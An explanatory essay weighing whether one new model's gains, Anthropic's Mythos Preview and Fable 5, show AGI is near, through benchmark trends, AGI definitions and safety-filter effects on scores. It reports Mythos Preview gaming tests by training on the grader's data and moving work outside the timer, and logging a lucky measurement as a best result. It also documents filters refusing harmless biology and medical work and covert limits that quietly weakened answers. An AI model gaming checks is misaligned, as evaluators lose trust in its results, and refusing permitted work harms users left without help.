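# Does one new AI model's leap in ability show that artificial general intelligence is near?

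## The inference from one new model to near-term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People disagree about whether any system qualifies, partly because they define AGI differently. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind release new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) every few months. When a new model does much better than the last, some people conclude that AGI is close. Others reply that a single model provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

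The argument can start from a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to sell to the public. The company instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model's new strength was finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, describes a "striking leap" in test scores over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gives the cyber skills as the main reason for not releasing the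 model to the public.

Less than three months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to Anthropic, it shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, an upgrade to Mythos Preview offered only to vetted users. Fable 5 adds safety filters that pass requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This time Anthropic stressed the model's progress on long, general work. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The model also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with helper software. It cost less than half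 as much to use as Mythos Preview. Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because someone had found a way around the filters, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access.

Opinion split within those few days. A programmer who writes as Taelin, quoted by Mowshowitz, found after an hour that Fable 5 solved every puzzle he kept for testing new models, and called this his "personal singularity moment". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that some users on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, called the same model an incremental improvement. Many scientists complained that the filters kept them from using it at all. One medical physicist told other users that the model was useless in that job, where the word "nuclear" comes up often.

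### When a gain is a step change

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. New frontier models nearly always beat their predecessors on some benchmarks, so a record score is more or less expected. A step change is a gain between successive models that is larger than expected from the earlier trend.

People can disagree about whether Fable 5 is a revolution or a routine upgrade, depending on whether they look at its coding score or its results on work tasks. It scored about 90% on Vibe Code Bench, a coding test on which The Decoder notes that no model had passed 20% six months before. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 53%, about seven points above Opus 4.8. On GDPval-AA, which covers realistic work tasks, Mowshowitz puts its lead over Opus 4.8 at 42 points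 on a chess-style rating scale, which corresponds to winning 56% of head-to-head comparisons.

### Three definitions of AGI

The meaning of "AGI", the other half of the inference, is no more settled. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard, this means the system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing each action. The definition measures AGI against the labour market, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

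Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. In a January interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he asked for all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all". The system would have to be able to produce a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did; solving a hard physics problem would not be enough. Hassabis also included physical intelligence, since people control their bodies with great skill. He answered the objection that such a system would already be superintelligent by saying that individual humans have done all of these things, so the human brain is evidently capable of them.

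The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a third standard, which it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". This standard excludes physical skills and compares the AI with the best people in each field, whereas OpenAI's definition requires only that a system outperform "humans".

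Suppose a company builds a model that handles accounts, contracts, customer service and ordinary programming on its own, and does these jobs better than the people who now hold them. The best lawyers and engineers still outperform it, and it has never produced an original scientific theory. If the kinds of jobs it does make up most of the economy's valuable work, the model is AGI under OpenAI's Charter. It fails the TED-AI standard because top experts outperform it, and it fails Hassabis's because it lacks the highest forms of creativity. If the model improved until it matched the best experts at every mental task, but had no robot to control, it would meet the TED-AI standard and still fail Hassabis's. Even its status under the Charter would be debatable, because much valuable work, such as nursing and construction, requires physical labor.

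These differences matter in practice. Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman considered AGI under-defined and wished everyone could agree that it had already "whooshed by". Hassabis said "absolutely not", and objected to turning a scientific term into a marketing one. Two people can therefore agree on everything a new model does and still disagree on whether AGI has already arrived.

Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. In the January interview, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. By July he had shortened that estimate, writing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". His definition again required all the brain's cognitive capabilities. In August he gave up the post of chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chair, and wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led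 by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Someone who applies these forecasts to OpenAI's looser definition would expect AGI even earlier.

### The argument in steps

People who move from a strong new model to an early date for AGI seldom spell out how they get there. Written out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The performance that users and testers observe reflects the model's own ability.
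2. The gain over earlier models exceeds what the trend predicted.
3. The cause of the extra gain will persist, so that later models benefit too.
4. The skills that the tests measure are general, of the kind that AGI requires.
5. Therefore, people should expect AGI sooner than they did before the model appeared.

Observed performance can understate a new model's ability, as when a filter hands a question to a weaker model. It can also overstate that ability if the model saw the test questions during training or found a trick that earns points without doing the task. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview using such tricks. In a forecasting test, the model found the data that the grader would use for scoring and trained its forecasting program on them. In a test of how fast it could make code run, it moved the work to where the timer was not running. Anthropic threw out the affected runs, but a tester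 who missed the tricks would have credited the model with an ability it had not shown.

A real gain does not show that a model beat the trend if earlier models' progress already predicted its score, or if the trend is too uncertain to tell. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined many benchmarks into one index and compared the index's rate of increase before and after a chosen date. The later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date, and the new model's score had large error bars. A model can also be ahead of the trend in only one field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build working attacks. That result does not show how far ahead it was in law or biology.

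Whether faster progress continues after a jump depends on what caused the jump. A company that trains a much larger model than before, or makes one good discovery, may get a single jump and then return to its old pace. If AI systems themselves had sped up the research, there would be more reason to expect further jumps, because each model would help build the next. Based on interviews with the staff involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. It said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue with later models.

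Finally, a leap in test scores may not reflect a general improvement. Tests favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and a model may improve greatly at those while staying unreliable elsewhere. Mythos Preview did better than top human performers on Anthropic's automated research tasks, but the company judged that in daily use it was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one failure that Anthropic described, a user had asked for faster code, and the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. How much such failures matter depends again on the definition of AGI. Skill at computer work would satisfy much of OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't contribute to the physical intelligence that Hassabis wants.

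If all four premises hold, they show only that AGI should come sooner than people had thought. Whether it is near depends on what they thought before. A person who expected AGI in 2070 could bring the date forward by ten years and still not call it near. If a premise fails, AGI could still be near, because the ordinary trend may lead there quickly. On 2 April 2026, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Its reasons included two developments that didn't require any single model to break the trend: the steady, fast growth in the length of coding tasks that successive models could complete, and the rapid spread of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software largely on their own.

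### Who holds what

Some industry leaders think AGI is near or already here. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that future observers may date its arrival to the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Business Standard reports both remarks, along with a reply from ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of the tests on which Astra excelled. ARC Prize said the result does not prove AGI, because the test consists of closed, rule-bound environments unlike the real world.

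Hassabis expects AGI within a few years, but in January he thought it probably still needed one or two big breakthroughs, including a way for models to keep learning after training. Mowshowitz considered Fable 5 the best model in the world by a substantial margin, though not an "Earth-shattering" one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, distrusted how Anthropic had presented the model class, which had gone from "too dangerous to release" to public sale in two months. He thought people had fallen for a routine. The software engineer Addy Osmani calls Fable 5 a step change and worries, in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, that talk of AGI draws attention away from what the model can do.

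## How safety filters change what users and testers see

The argument's first premise, that observed performance reflects the model's own ability, is hard to check for Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called safety classifiers screen requests to the model. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model may answer in Fable 5's place, or the user may get no answer. Testers who overlook this can credit Fable 5 with another model's answers, or mark it down for questions that the classifiers blocked.

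### What happens to a request

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train a competing model). Two days later, Anthropic extended them to the development of frontier AI models. It had at first restricted that subject without telling users when the limits applied.

Suppose a student asks Fable 5, in Anthropic's web or phone app, how antibodies bind to a virus. If no classifier flags the question, Fable 5 answers it. Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance in such cases effectively the same as that of Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. If a classifier does flag the question, the app passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the student which model answered. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

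When a developer sends the same question through Anthropic's programming interface (API), the default is instead to block a flagged request and return a refusal with a reason, according to the system card. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, the company's guide for developers (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), lists three categories of block: cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Developers can have Anthropic's servers retry blocked requests on Opus 4.8, but they must ask for this in every call, so any part of a program that omits the setting will still get refusals for flagged requests. Fable 5 can also decline a request itself, without any classifier, and the API reports both kinds of refusal with the same code.

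A classifier can also interrupt Fable 5 after it has begun an answer. If fallback is on, Opus 4.8 then continues the unfinished text, so a single answer can contain text from both models. Later turns go straight to Opus 4.8, and nothing in the text of those answers marks the change. The usage record is the reliable source, because it lists the models that worked on each turn. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics will be wrong if they are based on the model a developer requested rather than the one that answered.

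In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put thousands of medical questions to the model through the API and recorded both early and late blocks. On one test, 266 of 305 refusals were empty, and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked. None of the 1,945 refusals in their study led to a fallback. They thought this contradicted Anthropic's description, but it matches the API's default behaviour.

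### Why most flagged requests are harmless

If few requests are harmful, even an accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless ones. The share of flagged requests that really are harmful is the classifier's precision:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the sensitivity (the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches), and f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests that it flags). Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. To raise that share to half, Anthropic would have to cut the false-positive rate about a hundredfold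 without missing any more harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also argues that good and bad purposes can require the same work. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril first isolated toxic components of snake venom.

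Many of the false alarms therefore came from Anthropic's choice of what to block. The Decoder reports that the filters blocked a question about how mosquitoes transmit malaria, which is harmless but clearly about biology. Other flags look more like mistakes. One user complained that the system had treated work on MRI scans as bioterrorism.

### How often the filters act

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the classifiers could flag a much smaller share of individual requests. The figure is also an average over all users, and a biologist would have seen far more fallbacks than an accountant.

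Other published rates measure different things. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gives Anthropic's estimate of roughly 0.03% of traffic, which covers only the limits on AI-development requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 stepped in on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of those tasks were science questions, which are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. The rate on Humanity's Last Exam was 9%.

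Refusal rates vary widely between specialised tests. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis of a rare disease from a list of symptoms. The security company Endor Labs gave the model 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no safety refusals. Its benchmark tests whether a model can write secure code, while the classifiers mainly target attacks.

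### How testers scored the model

A tester who lets Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions gets a blended score:

blended score = (1 − r)F + rO

In this formula, r is the share of tasks that go to Opus 4.8, F is Fable 5's success rate on the tasks it completes, and O is Opus 4.8's success rate on the tasks it takes over. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the second term disappears and the score is (1 − r)F. If the tester leaves out the refused tasks, the score is F.

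Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, published enough detail about a later model to fill in the formula. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.02% with fallback on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. The score drops to 79.03% if the 23 tasks (of 267) that needed a fallback count as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 211 of the 244 tasks it completed alone, or 86%, and the older fallback models passed 16 of the other 23, or 70%.

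Whether Fable 5 looked excellent or poor could depend on how refusals were counted. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% with fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 correctly answered the questions that account for the 37.6-point difference, so it must have handled more than a third of the test. Neither score shows how Fable 5 would have done on those questions. On the overall Vals Index, which covers economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI noted at the launch that fallbacks had mainly affected four tests, including GPQA and Terminal-Bench.

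Artificial Analysis counted all the fallback answers toward Fable 5's score, and the model came first on its index with 64.9 points. Including these answers makes little difference when few questions go to the other model and the two models' scores are close. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models are seven points apart, the fallbacks lowered Fable 5's score by less than one point if the refused 9% were typical questions.

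In cybersecurity, the filters hide nearly all of Mythos 5's advantage. Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on tests of building working attacks, but Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers send such work to the older model. A member of the public who tested only Fable 5 would therefore have found no leap in hacking skill. The classifiers also affect some coding tests. Mowshowitz reports scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 on ProgramBench but no score for Fable 5, because its classifiers block the tasks.

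In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had done what, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each change of model there. The test is built from projects that professionals had already completed, covering 55 fields of computer-based work. Fable 5 fully passed 22.0% of the public tasks using Claude Code. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% with the same tool, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% with a tool called Codex.

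*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the evaluators' scores of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. It also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. These figures are inconsistent with an average of 22.0%, which would require Opus 4.8 to have taken over about 15% of the tasks. A 35% share would give an average of 21.0%. At least one of the figures must refer to a different set of tasks or count refusals differently. The ranking is the same either way, since even Fable 5's 22.8% is below GPT-5.5's overall result.

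ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests. It objected to Anthropic's new rule of keeping all requests to Mythos-class models, and their outputs, for 30 days. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety purposes and not to train models. But ARC Prize keeps part of its test private and would not hand over those questions on these terms.

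### Why the answered tasks are not a fair sample

If testers leave out the refused questions, every remaining answer comes from Fable 5. But because the classifiers flag questions by subject, the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full test.

On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions and got another 36 wrong, for a score of 79.7%, while Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%. On the 1,051 questions it answered, Fable 5 scored 96.6%. From results like this, Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models wherever it answers. However, Opus 4.8's 95.0% includes the questions Fable 5 refused, and these were a different mix: 92% were basic science, compared with 45% of the answered ones. The study's counts imply that Opus 4.8 scored between 94% and 98% on the questions Fable 5 answered, so it is unclear which model did better on them.

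The selection was even stronger on RareBench. Fable 5 refused nearly all the cases of inherited metabolic disease. In one subset it refused only about half the cases, and those it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The type of disease did not fully explain the refusals, since the model answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third. Only six answers to the original questions were left to score, far too few to measure the model's skill at diagnosis.

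*DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, checks whether Fable 5 refused the harder tasks, rating difficulty by how eight other models performed. Average difficulty was 0.262 for the tasks Fable 5 answered and 0.309 for those it refused, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *DISCERN* still does not treat the refusals as random, and it gives Fable 5 no separate overall score. Its combined score uses Fable 5's results for tasks it finished and the newer Claude Opus 5's results for tasks Fable 5 refused. Opus 5 starts each of those tasks from the beginning, whereas a live fallback can continue Fable 5's unfinished work.

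The flags can also cluster in one part of a test. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark in which a main AI agent directs a team of others, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 124 times, mostly in a single security scenario. An unrelated software fault then stalled that scenario. The testers replaced Fable 5's result with a direct run of Opus 4.8, which completed one of six rounds, and this lowered Fable 5's listed score.

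### The hidden limits on AI development

For the first days after the launch, one restriction, unlike the rest, made Fable 5's answers less effective without the user knowing. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, it applied to requests about building frontier AI models, such as the design of training systems or specialised chips. Anthropic's possible methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, and retraining a small part of the model. The company wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards.

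Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI criticized the imbalance of power, because Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Interconnects asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for the other subjects.

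Goldman reports that by 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. On 11 June it changed the system card, and flagged requests about frontier AI development now led to an ordinary fallback. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because hidden limits can be narrower and flag very few harmless requests. It said visible limits are easier to work around, so it would have to make them broader. The change therefore gave users more openness but also more false alarms, at least for a time.

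A hidden limit is worse than a refusal for measuring the model, because testers can count refusals, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like a lack of skill. The limits also applied to the skill that would let one model help build the next, so a poor result on such work from the first two days may reflect the limits rather than the model's ability.

### Withdrawal and return

When the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 on 12 June, Anthropic also suspended Mythos 5. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* links the suspension to US export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Public access through the API resumed on 1 July.

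Mercor, a company that had tested the model in June, tested it again after it came back with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, had fallen from about 65.5% to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involve finding faults in running software from its logs and measurements, where the score dropped from about 70% to 50%. The score on APEX-Agents, which covers professional work such as law and banking, barely changed.

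Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flags more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. The steady result on professional work supports this explanation, since a general decline in the model would probably have shown up there too. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, so if the diverted tasks were typical, it must have handled about half of the test. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 20 points to 9.5, so someone who first tried the model in July would have thought it a much smaller advance than someone who had tried it in June.

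### Narrower filters and Fable 5.1

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the broad biology classifier with a narrower one. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with most everyday health questions and with more clinical work. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

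Its successor, Fable 5.1, followed on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In its system card, Anthropic promises fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but expects the filters to trigger more often than Opus 5's. The company kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity than the model before it. If Anthropic does the same with later models, the public may again find it hard to see further gains in hacking skill.

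Independent tests of Fable 5.1 still depended on how testers handled refusals. Vals AI found that the model often refused tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, and ran it with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. LatchBio tested the model on biology benchmarks and found that the refusal rate also varied with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time with Claude Code. On most of the benchmarks, Opus 5 had refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi.

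## Testing whether a new model is above the trend

The argument's second premise is that a new model gained more than the trend predicted. To check this, a tester needs a scale that covers both old and new models, a line through the earlier models' scores, and a measure of how far models' scores usually fall from that line. A single benchmark is rarely useful for long enough to provide all three. On a hard test, early models all score near 0%, and a few years later the best models all score near 100%, so much of the time it is hard to tell from the scores which model is better.

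### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, combines many benchmarks to get round this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Every model has a capability, every benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and the model's expected score depends on the gap between them:

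score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The slope matters because the same gain in capability can raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another. Someone who watches only a steep benchmark could mistake an ordinary gain for a step change. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

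Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on. It doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise in scores over the years isn't built into the method.

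The scale is arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that a score means nothing in isolation, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. People can therefore use the index to compare gains and rates of progress, but no score on it marks the point at which a model becomes AGI.

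Every score except the two anchors has a 90% interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In the data that Epoch AI used for a trend analysis in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8), and the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9). Fable 5's lead is small compared with either interval. Intervals tend to be wider for models far from the anchors, as new record holders are. Fable 5's interval is about twice as wide as that of o3, a 2025 model that scored 147.

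One number also cannot describe every skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A company that concentrates on coding can therefore make more progress in coding than its models' index scores suggest.

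### The speed-up of 2024

Whether a model is above the trend depends on which years the trend covers, because progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the previous two years. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and this length grew 40% faster from October 2024. Ho and colleagues used a computer to estimate when the pace most likely changed, and also got April 2024. Progress after that date was 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling they required to call it an acceleration.

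Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later models. On three of the four measures of ability, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

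By September 2026, the record scores of reasoning models had been rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for other models. The first rate is based on 13 record-setting models and the second on 10, so the difference does not depend on any single release.

The shape of the trend is less certain than the speed-up. Several curves that bend upwards predicted the scores nearly as well as the two straight lines did. If progress follows such a curve, new models will tend to score above a straight line, and a company that tests its latest model against that line can mistake ordinary progress for a step change.

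### Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its earlier models using the AECI, its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic puts internal and external benchmarks on a common scale and can estimate a model's score from whichever tests were run on it. Many of the internal benchmarks are unpublished, so outsiders cannot reproduce AECI scores, and the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

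Anthropic reported that progress sped up by 1.86 to 4.3 times. Each figure is a slope ratio, calculated by dividing the slope of a line through Anthropic's best models after a chosen date by the slope of a line through those before it. Splitting the models at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, shows the rate of progress rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Splitting them at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows it rising from 15.7 to 67.4.

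Moving the break by one model barely affected the earlier rate, which rests on a longer run of models, but it more than doubled the later one. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the model at the break lies exactly on the old line and the new model lies J points above it. The new line must gain those J points on the old one in the time since the break, so:

slope ratio = 1 + J / (s × g)

In this formula, s is the old rate in points a year and g is the number of years since the break. Because g is in the denominator, a short gap makes the ratio large. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old line that rose 13.6 points a year. Placing the break at the release of Opus 4.5, 134 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives a ratio of 2.2. Placing it at the release of Opus 4.6, 61 days before the announcement, gives 3.6, even though the model and its score are the same.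 Anthropic's published ratios are even further apart, presumably because real models do not lie exactly on the line.

The announcement date has a similar effect. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the figure would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6. Errors in the score matter too, because when two models are only 61 days apart, one extra point for the second raises the apparent rate of progress by six points a year, more than a third of the old rate.

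Ho and colleagues had already found that tests of this kind raise many false alarms. They created artificial data with a known rate of progress and had a computer look for a break in the trend. When they doubled the pace for all models, with a moderate amount of noise, the test detected the change within two to three months. When they left the pace unchanged, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the least favourable conditions. Even if the test detected every real doubling, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report an acceleration when the pace had doubled as when it hadn't changed. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further, alongside other evidence.

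Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card compares both models with the line through Anthropic's eight best models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the normal error. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the line and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

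Anthropic therefore released an ordinary model, Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing an exceptional one, Mythos Preview. This counts against the idea that all of the company's models had suddenly started improving faster, although nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its successor. Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio, because that test uses only models that set a new company record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. The test is therefore slow to show a return to normal, since it excludes the next few ordinary models after an exceptional one. At the old rate, Anthropic would have needed until about September to match Mythos Preview's score.

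The models Anthropic released that September were still above its old trend, about five months after it first rose above it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models' system card, reports that their AECI score was right on the trend of the Mythos era. Anthropic may have begun improving faster, or it may have made one jump and then continued at its former pace from a higher level. The scores alone are not enough to tell which, because they cover only a handful of models over five months.

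### Fable 5 and the industry's trend

A trend based on more models is steadier. Epoch AI's September data include every reasoning model that set a new record on the index when it came out. Twelve of them came out before Fable 5, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. A straight line fitted to their scores by least squares (which minimizes the sum of the squared errors) rises by 14.0 points a year.

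The line predicts a score of 161.8 for 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. The model scored 162.5, which is 0.7 points above the trend, or less than three weeks ahead of it. The earlier models' scores were typically about 1.2 points above or below the line. Given that scatter and the uncertainty in the line itself, the next record holder should score between about 159.3 and 164.3 nine times out of ten, and Fable 5 was well inside that range. The range is wider if we also allow for errors in the benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does.

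Adding Fable 5 to the calculation raises the slope only from 14.0 to 14.2 points a year. With a dozen models spread over 19 months, an error of one point in the last score changes the slope by about a quarter of a point a year. The same error changed the rate by six points a year when the comparison used two models two months apart.

The rate of gain from one record holder to the next varies much more than the slope of the trend line. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out seven weeks earlier, a rate of 24 points a year. Fable 5 came out seven weeks after that and added 0.8 points, a rate of 6 points a year. Someone who looked only at the latest gain would have concluded that progress sped up sharply in April and slowed sharply in June.

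A model can be on this trend and still be a big improvement on anything a user has tried before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* records that the model ranked second out of 151 when OpenAI released it in December 2025, and joint 44th out of 242 by late November 2026. People who switch to a new model after several months with an old one may well notice a leap, even if the new model has gained no more than the trend predicted.

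### A leap for Anthropic

Fable 5 looked much more exceptional when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, because those models had been less capable than the industry's best. The table compares four of the company's models with Epoch AI's trend line, which includes Fable 5.

| Model | Release date (2026) | ECI score | Trend line on that date | Difference in points | Difference in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
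| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 154.98 | 157.14 | −2.16 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.93 | 159.86 | −3.93 | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.73 | 161.49 | −3.76 | −3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 | +0.4 |

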